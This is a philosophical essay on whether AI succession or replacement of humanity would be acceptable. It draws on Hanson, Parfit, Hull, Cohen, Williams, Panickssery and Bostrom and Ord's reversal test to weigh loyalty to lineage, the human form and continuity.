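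It also matters how much gets copied. *The selfish machine*, an essay on whether selection would make AIs selfish, describes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which separates typical cases of natural selection from marginal ones partly by how faithfully things copy themselves. We can also ask how faithful the copying is with AIs and culture. An AI that writes a moving love letter has inherited something from the people whose letters it learned from, but it may not have inherited their love. When Hanson told Katja Grace that ChatGPT cares about Star Trek versus Star Wars, she answered that it could pretend to care, briefly. Hanson replied that its descendants really will care.

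AIs would also descend from humans in a much more centralised way than children do. Hundreds of millions of couples raise children, each in their own way, so if some of them raise a cruel child, the rest of humanity changes little. AIs inherit culture from the writing of a huge number of people, but employees at a handful of companies decide which behaviour to reward. A company can then make millions of copies of the result. One bad decision could affect a whole lineage, and most people alive today would have had no say in it.

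Hanson told Mowshowitz that AIs could carry on some of our key choices, such as the choice between democracy and autocracy. Societies inherit many choices this way, including where cities are and which languages people speak. Mowshowitz replied that we don't know how to pass such things on to AIs.

Even ordinary descent doesn't make every outcome acceptable. Mowshowitz said he might be sad if a grandchild squandered his fortune, but a grandchild could do worse things that would make him wish the child had never been born. He asked how bad AIs would have to be before Hanson wished nobody had built them. Hanson said he would wish that if he preferred a future in which humans lived for some further number of years and then went extinct. So he agrees that what descendants do can matter more than their being descendants, although he finds such judgements very hard to make.

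### Can natural selection tell us what to value?

Hanson also argues that people could identify either with the particular features of an Earth human or with a lineage whose later members might be quite different. As Lantz paraphrases him, he expects a creature loyal mainly to its lineage to win out over one loyal to its "current configuration", because a creature willing to adapt is by definition more adaptive.

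This is probably true as a forecast. If conditions keep changing, lineages that don't change will tend to shrink or disappear. But it predicts which attitude will be common in the distant future, and people today want to know which attitude is right. Aaronson told Hanson that only moral reasoning could settle what kinds of partiality he should have. Hanson replied that his theory could be a moral reason. He thinks people often don't know what they want, so if a theory predicts that they will want something, that might give them some reason to endorse it.

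Evolutionary theory can also give us reason to doubt that descent matters morally. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to challenge them. If people feel loyal to their lineage only because loyal ancestors left more descendants, they would feel this loyalty whether or not lineages mattered morally, so the feeling is poor evidence that they do. Attachment to the present human body may have a similar origin and be open to the same doubt.

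Anyone who took all their values from natural selection would have very few. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection in the long run favours creatures that value reproducing themselves and their parts. He warns that selection doesn't favour you just because one of your habits is spreading. If your actions lead to more use of the colour purple, you haven't necessarily gained anything in evolutionary terms. This is awkward for his claim about mind children, because an AI civilisation that kept our markets and jokes but had no humans might be more like a world with extra purple than a success for humanity.

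Another problem is that Hanson allows an exception to his view that siding with biological minds against artificial ones makes no evolutionary sense. In *Fertile Factions*, he says it could make sense for people who expect to be less able than others to pass on their ideas and mental traits to AIs. That could easily be most people. If AIs took 90% of their culture from 10 people in every 100, the other 90 would each supply only about 0.11%, when an equal share would be 1%.

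Hanson would reply that AI would make civilisation vastly bigger. In this example, there would be more copies of the 90 people's ideas than before if the total grew more than ninefold. But few people measure their success by how many copies of their ideas exist. Someone with no home, income or grandchildren would take little comfort in a trillion AIs sharing their tastes.

A reader of *Fertile Factions* gave a darker example of what can spread. If selfish people ruin the world for short-term profit, their descendants may inherit the wasteland because the altruists will have died out. Selection would then have favoured selfishness, but ruining the world would still have been wrong.

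People can also use loyalty to a lineage to argue against AI succession. *Alignment and succession* argues that you and your lineage should be allowed to keep living and holding power even if somebody "proved" that something else would be better. A commenter asked why AIs shouldn't take the same attitude and claim everything for themselves. If both sides are loyal only to their own lineage, they can't use that loyalty to decide how to share the world.

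### Is a lineage like a single life?

Aaronson has a more personal reason for caring about continuity. He has little in common with his two-year-old self, who knew nothing about quantum computing or most of the other things he now values. Yet he identifies with that child, because he can identify with himself at 30, who could identify with himself at 20, and so on back to age two. Perhaps humanity could identify with its distant successors in the same way.

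The philosopher Derek Parfit analyzed such chains in detail in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and continuing to hold a belief or a desire. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if there are enough of these connections between them. From one day to the next, Parfit counts as enough at least half the number that nearly every real person has. Psychological continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old woman may remember almost nothing of her first day at school and still be continuous with the girl who went there.

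Parfit argues that these relations are what matters in survival, and that there is no deeper fact about whether someone is the same person. Connections come in degrees, so they can weaken over a long life even though the chain of connections never breaks.

The lineage in the 1% example behaves similarly. If we borrow Parfit's threshold and count two generations as strongly connected when they share at least half their values, people would be strongly connected to their descendants for 68 generations, or about 2,000 years. The chain of descent could continue for a million years, but by then there might be nothing left that the first generations had valued. An unbroken chain of ancestors also links us to fish, and nobody thinks this means we have preserved what fish valued.

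Parfit's account also fits groups in other ways. He compared persons to nations, which exist just because people live together in certain ways on a certain territory. Similarly, once we know everything about how our descendants resemble us and what they inherited, there may be no further fact about whether they are "still humanity". His account also helps Hanson's case because it doesn't require shared DNA. Parfit thought any cause could be good enough if it produced the right psychological connections. An AI that really carried on human memories, intentions and affections could therefore be closer to us, in the way that matters, than a biological descendant who had lost them all.

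But this does not support replacing humans. Parfit discussed cases in which one person divides into two, and argued that the original person's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in survival. A lineage can also divide. If AIs carried on human culture, humans could continue beside them without weakening the AIs' continuity with us.

People can also easily confuse having successors with surviving. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that a host at a Silicon Valley dinner party told guests who worked in AI that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. If uploading worked, it might let a person survive in Parfit's sense, but it would continue somebody who already exists rather than create somebody new, as having a child does.

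The comparison between a lineage and a life is weakest when applied to actual people. You wake up each morning with nearly all the memories and intentions you had the night before, whereas a baby is born with none of its parents' memories. Parents can tell their children about the past and teach them to care about the same things, but the children may refuse, and they never remember living their parents' lives. By Parfit's standard, even a parent and child who share 99% of their values are much less connected than you are to yourself yesterday.

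Continuity isn't always reassuring within one life either. Someone with dementia may change very little from one day to the next and keeps the same body, but the loss can still be terrible. Parfit also describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that gives away the land and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her not to revoke it even if his older self begs her to. He doesn't want his older self to decide what happens to the land merely because the two are continuous.

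When one person changes, the same person usually lives with the result. A student who gives up years of free time to become a doctor may later enjoy the career and think the sacrifice was worth it. But no one lives through the whole history of a lineage. If people today lost their livelihoods or their lives so that AIs could flourish later, the AIs would get the benefits, and nothing would make up for what those people lost.

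## Should a humanist value the human form as it now is?

People who want humanity to survive may have different things in mind. Some care about the people now alive. Some care about the human form, meaning here the biological type with its typical body, mind and range of feelings. Others care about capacities such as love, humour and reasoning, whoever has them, or about a tradition of languages, stories, institutions and projects that each generation learns from the last. Most humanists value all of these and have never had to choose, because so far they have always existed together.

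Natural evolution and AI would pull them apart in different ways:

| What a humanist may value | Effect of natural evolution | Effect of replacement by AI |
|---|---|---|
| The people now alive | None, since they will die long before the species changes much | Death, or at best a life without human successors |
| The biological type | Slow change, probably beyond recognition within ten million years | An end, perhaps within decades |
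| Capacities such as love and reasoning | They last while they help people leave descendants, and may weaken later | They last only if the AIs really have them |
| A continuing tradition | Human learners carry it on and keep changing it | AIs might carry it on, distort it or drop it |

The argument from evolution doesn't reassure a humanist who cares only about the people now alive. It works best against someone who cares mainly about the human biological type, which would have disappeared anyway if humans kept having descendants for long enough. So it matters whether the type is worth caring about.

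### Does a species have an essence?

The philosopher of biology David Hull attacked the idea of a fixed human nature in "On Human Nature" (1986). On the traditional view, humans have an essence, a set of properties that all humans and only humans have. René Descartes, for example, thought that only humans could use language to give a sensible answer to anything said to them.

Hull replied that species don't work like that. Members of a species vary, and traits that all of them share and no other species has are "temporary, contingent and relatively rare," a phrase quoted in *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery 2008). A person who never learns to speak, for example, is still human. Hull also didn't think it would help to count an animal as human if it has enough traits from a list, because biologists who looked only at which traits tend to go together found that they could divide organisms into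 species in any number of ways.

If Hull is right that there is no human essence, our descendants can't lose it by evolving. People today are members of a changing population at one point in its history, and nothing in biology makes their form the true human form.

Machery accepts all this but thinks that a more modest human nature remains, made up of the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Describing it is like describing a bird species in a field guide. For example, most humans walk on two legs, flinch at a sudden noise and have two parents who invest in them. A trait can be part of human nature even if some humans lack it and other animals have it. The belief that water is wet doesn't count, although nearly everybody holds it, because people learn it for themselves. Shame probably counts, as a modified form of an emotion found in the ancestors we share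 with the great apes.

There is a typical human form, and people could miss it if it disappeared. But describing that form doesn't imply that it should stay the same, just as a field guide can describe robins without implying that they should never change. Machery likewise says that human nature can change and that nothing is wrong with a person who lacks part of it. One of his examples of a trait in human nature is bias against outsiders, which few humanists would want to preserve for its own sake.

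Philosophers still disagree about whether "human nature" refers to anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*. Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, rejects essences and objects to sorting traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't. Ramsey instead proposes describing how human traits cluster. None of these accounts is by itself a reason to keep the traits humans have now.

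### Loving humanity for what it can do

Jonathan Glover argued in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) that we shouldn't rule out changing human nature. Glover remarked that keeping the human race as it is would suit anyone who could watch the television news and be satisfied with the world. Glover also suggested, as Blackford (2021) describes in *Destiny and Desire*, that humans might one day reach the limit of what their brains can understand about the universe, and that their descendants might be thankful if someone had decided in advance to raise that limit.

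Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity's survival, takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). He loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish" (quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*). He thinks reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity.

An advantage of this view is that it lets us criticise ourselves. Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, points out that we can recognise both good and bad in human nature, so our standard of goodness must be at least partly independent of it. If we could make people less prone to violent aggression without damaging anything good, the fact that aggression is natural would be a poor reason to refuse.

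However, if only the capacity to flourish matters, it is hard to see why that capacity has to be human. Ord writes about humanity being transformed, and most of *The Precipice* warns against human extinction. But an AI might also be able to flourish, perhaps more than any human, and Ord's reason for loving humanity would then apply to it too.

Loving something for a quality isn't always a reason to trade it for something with more of that quality, and we don't usually treat it as one with people we love. Someone may fall in love with a partner for their wit and kindness and still not want to exchange them for a wittier and kinder person.

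### Cohen on keeping what already has value

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this thought into a general defence of a kind of conservatism in the essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). Cohen distinguished between preserving the total amount of value in the world and preserving the particular things that have it. If only the total mattered, we should demolish a fine old building whenever a slightly better one could stand in its place. Cohen thought we have a reason to keep the old building simply because it exists and is valuable. This reason gives no protection to injustice, and a big enough improvement could outweigh it.

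Cohen's argument applies most easily to the people now alive, but it may also apply to humanity, and Hull's view of species helps to show how. Hull sees a species as a particular historical thing, with a beginning, a location and perhaps an end, rather than as a type defined by a list of traits. On this view, people can cherish *Homo sapiens* in the way they cherish an old college.

An old college can still be the same college after 600 years in which it has replaced all its members, most of its rules and its roof, and begun to admit women. It wouldn't survive if someone knocked it down to make way for a better one. Cohen's reason therefore counts strongly against replacing humanity, but much less against letting it change.

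People can also treasure a feature of something for its own sake, such as the original front of a building. Similarly, someone might want human faces or human laughter to always exist. On Cohen's view, that wish deserves some weight, even if our descendants could have something better.

### Human nature as a ground of equality

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defended the human form in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) by arguing that human rights depend on a shared human nature. He thought that if we ignore the ways people differ, such as skin colour, class and talent, an essential human quality remains that entitles everyone to basic respect. He called it Factor X. It is the whole that reason, language, moral choice and emotion make up in a normal human being, rather than any one of them alone. If biotechnology produced several kinds of people, those with greater powers might stop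 regarding the others as equals.

Hull had already asked why people must be essentially the same to have human rights, and his question is a serious problem for Fukuyama. Two people may differ enormously in intelligence and still have the same right not to be tortured. We can base that right on the fact that each can suffer and has a life to lead.

Fukuyama's fear makes more sense as a prediction about behaviour. People have often treated others very badly when they saw them as a different kind of being. Blackford, who is sympathetic to enhancement, also worries that humans and posthumans might lack the spontaneous empathy people now have for each other, and that cooperation between them might break down.

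But this danger arises between groups that live at the same time. As long as people keep moving around and having children together, natural evolution changes the whole population together. In a million years our descendants could be very unlike us and still as similar to each other as we are. That wouldn't threaten equality, which requires at most that people resemble their contemporaries. AI is more worrying in this respect, because humans would have to live alongside beings with far greater powers.

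The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a different argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (published in English in 2003). He wrote that children can challenge and eventually reject their upbringing, but can't do the same with a genome their parents designed. He feared that designed children might not see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives and would never be on equal terms with their designers. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because he thought we can presume the child would agree to it.

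In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) reply to this kind of objection that parents already influence what their children are like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, diet and upbringing. They argue that anyone who thinks more influence would be bad should say whether less would be good. Habermas could answer that parents who influence their children in these ways are not designing them.

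Habermas objects to people designing other people. Even if he is right, his argument gives no reason to protect the human form from natural evolution, which has no designer, however strange the results. A programme to keep humans as they are would break his rule in every generation, because someone would have to check each child's genes against a standard set in our time.

### Agar on values for one's own species

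In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends "species relativism", the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Agar supports moderate enhancement, which might give people the abilities of today's elite athletes. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived.

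Agar admits that people want longer lives and better minds, but getting a great deal more of these could take away other things they value. Someone who might live for thousands of years could become terrified of accidents, for example, or lose interest in the people and causes they love now. Agar thinks people should judge such trade-offs by human standards, because those are the ones that matter to them.

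Blackford doubts that humans share enough standards to settle the question. People everywhere love their kin and want security, but beyond that their values vary widely. It may also be typically human to resent our limits and want to exceed them, in which case staying human wouldn't be one of our values.

Blackford also questions the role of species membership in Agar's argument. Agar counts as human anyone who belongs to *Homo sapiens*, a population whose members can breed with each other. He expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. But people who lived for a thousand years might still have children with people who didn't. If long life made them anxious and lonely, it would do so whether or not they still belonged to the species.

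The sound part of Agar's argument seems to be that gaining pleasures I can't now imagine wanting might add nothing to my life.

Anyone alive today could say the same, but the argument applies to people who change within their own lifetimes. Natural evolution doesn't change anyone that way, and by Agar's own relativism our distant descendants would be right to value their way of life rather than ours.

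### Taking humanity's side

Agar's view is open to the objection that judging by human standards is just a prejudice in favour of humans. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams accepts the word "prejudice" and defends favouring humans.

Williams starts by arguing that there is no cosmic point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. When we put humans first, he says, we need only mean that they are more important to us.

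Critics call this "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they fell back on false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such support. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental abilities.

The philosopher Peter Singer would judge the seriousness of killing an individual by whether it has properties such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than by whether it is human. Williams asks why these properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better with them in it, that again assumes the cosmic point of view.

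Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. After studying our history, they might even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some humans might feel bound to agree. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

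This shows that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea, but not how much it should count. Williams admits that group loyalties often come with lies and violence. He also says that if we met creatures who could argue with us, it would be a serious mistake to think that the only question was how we should treat them. If some AIs were such creatures, people could side with humanity and still have a duty to listen to their arguments.

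The loyalty Williams defends is also compatible with change in the human form. He compares the humans who resist the aliens to Basques defending their identity. Basque culture has changed over the centuries, and a Basque patriot can welcome that while refusing to let outsiders decide what it should become.

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, applies the same kind of partiality to AI. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

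Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference in her. One reader replied that biology also gave him a desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. That is a fair objection to treating an instinct as a justification. But most people who reflect on these instincts keep their love for their family and would rather be without their wish to hurt opponents. The same reader thought we might create beings who deserve more love than humans do, but he would want to meet them before accepting any successor.

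*Alignment and Succession* goes further and recommends "a certain territoriality", on which people may have goals without justifying them in objective terms.

*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that some utilitarians have the same preference without admitting it. They claim to count everyone's welfare equally, but according to the post, their usual case for delay assumes that the survival of the human species matters more. The post allows that they could have consistent reasons for delay, for example if AIs had no morally relevant consciousness. The charge is serious for people who claim to be impartial, but it doesn't apply to Williams or Panickssery, who state their partiality openly.

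### Would defenders of the human form stop natural change?

People tend to prefer what they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable option. Attachment to the human form might be the same kind of bias.

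Their reversal test is a way to find out. It has four steps:

1. Take a change to some trait that a person thinks would be bad, such as an increase in intelligence.
2. Ask the same person about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask them why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present one.

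The reasoning is that a trait could have many levels, and only a few of them can be so good that a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a remarkable coincidence if today's humans were at such a level for every trait.

Sometimes there is a good reason to think a human trait is best as it is. Evolution has probably matched the size of the heart to the size of the body quite well. Bostrom and Ord also accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are now. But that reason applies only to fast change. If people grew four inches taller over 10,000 years, they would replace all of these things many times along the way and could make the new ones fit.

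Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, adds a natural change. They imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brains, and that people take a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and because the therapy still works, people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even if there had never been a poison.

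We can put natural selection in place of the poison:

1. Suppose selection began to weaken human memory, and that it would lower the average by one standard deviation over 3,000 years.
2. If a safe remedy existed, most defenders of the human form would surely use it, so suppose that they edit people's genes to cancel the loss.
3. Later, conditions change and selection starts to favour good memories again, much as it reversed direction on the tuberculosis allele in ancient Europe. With the edits still in place, the average would now rise to one standard deviation above today's level.
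4. The defenders must decide whether to damage people's memories to bring them back to where they were in 2026.

People who would stop evolution from weakening human memory, but not from improving it, want to avoid losing memory rather than keep it at its present level. Most people wouldn't intervene at any stage if the length of our earlobes changed, which suggests that they don't value that part of the human form. They may want to protect some traits in both directions, such as fear, since too little gets people killed and too much makes them miserable. But when we consider the traits one by one, the wish to preserve the whole form usually becomes a wish to keep certain good things from getting worse.

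The test concerns whether a change would have good consequences, so it can't settle Habermas's complaint about who has the right to design whom. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test gives less definite results for very large changes, and a million years of evolution could bring very large ones. Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

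The test is less effective against Cohen's conservatism. A follower of Cohen holds that we have some extra reason to preserve valuable things that already exist. That is a reason to resist small changes in either direction, even if today's memory or height isn't the best possible. But it can't favour the human form of 2026 for ever, because the people of the year 5000 will have as much reason to keep their form as we have to keep ours. By the fourth step, people would already have better memories, and Cohen's reason would support keeping people as they then were.

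### What it would take to hold the form constant

Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean either the present level of a trait or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In everyday life the two are usually the same, but over long periods of evolution they differ. The human form will change if people leave nature alone, so anyone who wants to keep it as it is now will have to interfere.

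Selection now acts mainly through differences in family size, so the simplest policy for preserving the current human form would be to make every couple have exactly two children. This would be brutal, since it would forbid a third child and force parenthood on people who wanted none. It also wouldn't work, because people with harmful new mutations would leave as many descendants as everyone else, so those mutations would build up faster.

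A government could use embryo screening instead. Suppose one polygenic score were falling worldwide by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, about the rate for the education score in Iceland, and that some couples chose the higher-scoring of two embryos. The better of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Scores vary less between siblings than in the whole population, by a factor of about 0.71. The chosen child would therefore score about

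0.56 × 0.71 ≈ 0.40

standard deviations higher than a child born without screening. To cancel a fall of 0.03, about 7 or 8% of couples would have to do this. With roughly 130 million births a year in the world, that means about ten million screened births every year, even if every chosen embryo led to a birth.

That would hold the average of one score steady. Officials would need to do the same for every trait they wanted to keep, although alleles that affect one trait often affect others. They would also have to preserve human variety, since there is no single human form to copy. And they would have to choose a reference year, with no obvious reason to prefer the people of 2026 to those of 1700, who had somewhat different allele frequencies.

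To last a million years, the programme would need to span about 34,500 generations. People in any region that left the programme would start to change again, so it would probably need something like the single world authority that Bostrom thinks could control evolution. The history of government control over heredity is not encouraging. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them against their will.

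A milder policy would let people change unless they were about to lose something important, such as the ability to love their children. Since most inherited traits change slowly, each generation could watch for trouble and would usually have centuries to respond. But this policy would involve steering evolution, and it would allow the human form to change a great deal.

The argument from evolution takes as its baseline a future without new technology, where nobody could keep the human form from changing. Only a technologically advanced civilisation could do that, as in Haldane's story of people on Earth who stay much the same for millions of years. Such a civilisation might well have AI too.

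### What valuing humans commits people to

People can love something without wanting to stop it from changing. Someone may love English, know that English speakers in 2,000 years will probably be unable to read today's books, as most of us can't read *Beowulf* in the original, and still not want a law against new words. The same person can object strongly if a government bans English and makes everyone speak a superior invented language.

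Valuing the people now alive gives even less reason to hold the human form constant. Most people want to decide whether to have children, and with whom, and a programme to hold the form constant would have to take much of that freedom away. Only someone who valued the human form above nearly everything else would have to support such a programme. A person who values the form a little can regret that it will disappear and still think that saving it would require far too much sacrifice. But they can't then say that nothing of value would be lost through natural evolution.

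Whether people who accept slow evolutionary change must also accept replacement by AI depends on why they accept the change. If they accept it because they don't care about the human form, they can't object to AI for ending that form. They can still object that AI would kill people, destroy capacities they value or break off a tradition. If they accept slow change only because preventing it would be worse, they can also object to the loss of the human form.

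Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement, provided each generation endorses and gives birth to the next, so that nobody is replaced at any particular moment. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

She thinks she might accept a simulation that ran human evolution very fast, provided the simulated people were equally real and every one of them got to live, so her position isn't just a dislike of speed or computers. She values her children for themselves, not as a step towards better grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

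Natural evolution doesn't really meet Panickssery's condition, because nobody endorses a change in allele frequencies and hardly anybody notices one. She also calls biology and evolution a reliable process of "improvement + reflection", which is too generous, since evolution spread the coeliac allele. But she can reject replacement without trusting evolution, because slow change lets each generation live its own life and have children, while the llamas' takeover ends that for good.

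Humanists disagree more deeply about a gentler case. Suppose people freely had fewer and fewer children, lived out their lives in comfort, and left the world to AIs that could love, reason and carry on human science and art. No one would be killed, and the biological type is the only thing in the table at the start that would certainly be lost. Someone who loves humanity only for its capacity to flourish might find little to regret, but anyone who shares Panickssery's partiality, or Cohen's attachment to existing things, would still think it sad that the human line had ended when it could have continued.

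The comparison with evolution can't settle the disagreement, but it does show that the person who objects can't base the objection on the present human form, which wouldn't have lasted indefinitely anyway. They have to say that they want humans to have descendants, even very different ones.

Such people may not need to stop others from changing. Blackford recounts a 1929 prediction by the scientist J. D. Bernal that humanity would divide into one group that developed a balanced human life and another that went "groping unsteadily beyond it". A reader of Panickssery's post proposed a similar division, in which people with ordinary hopes for their families would get everything within a billion light years and enthusiasts for transformed minds would get the rest. Another reader objected that no division of space can settle every dispute, because some people care intensely about what happens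 on the other side of the border. Someone who thinks it cruel to let animals suffer, or to bring up children under harsh religious rules, will still object when it happens in a distant galaxy.
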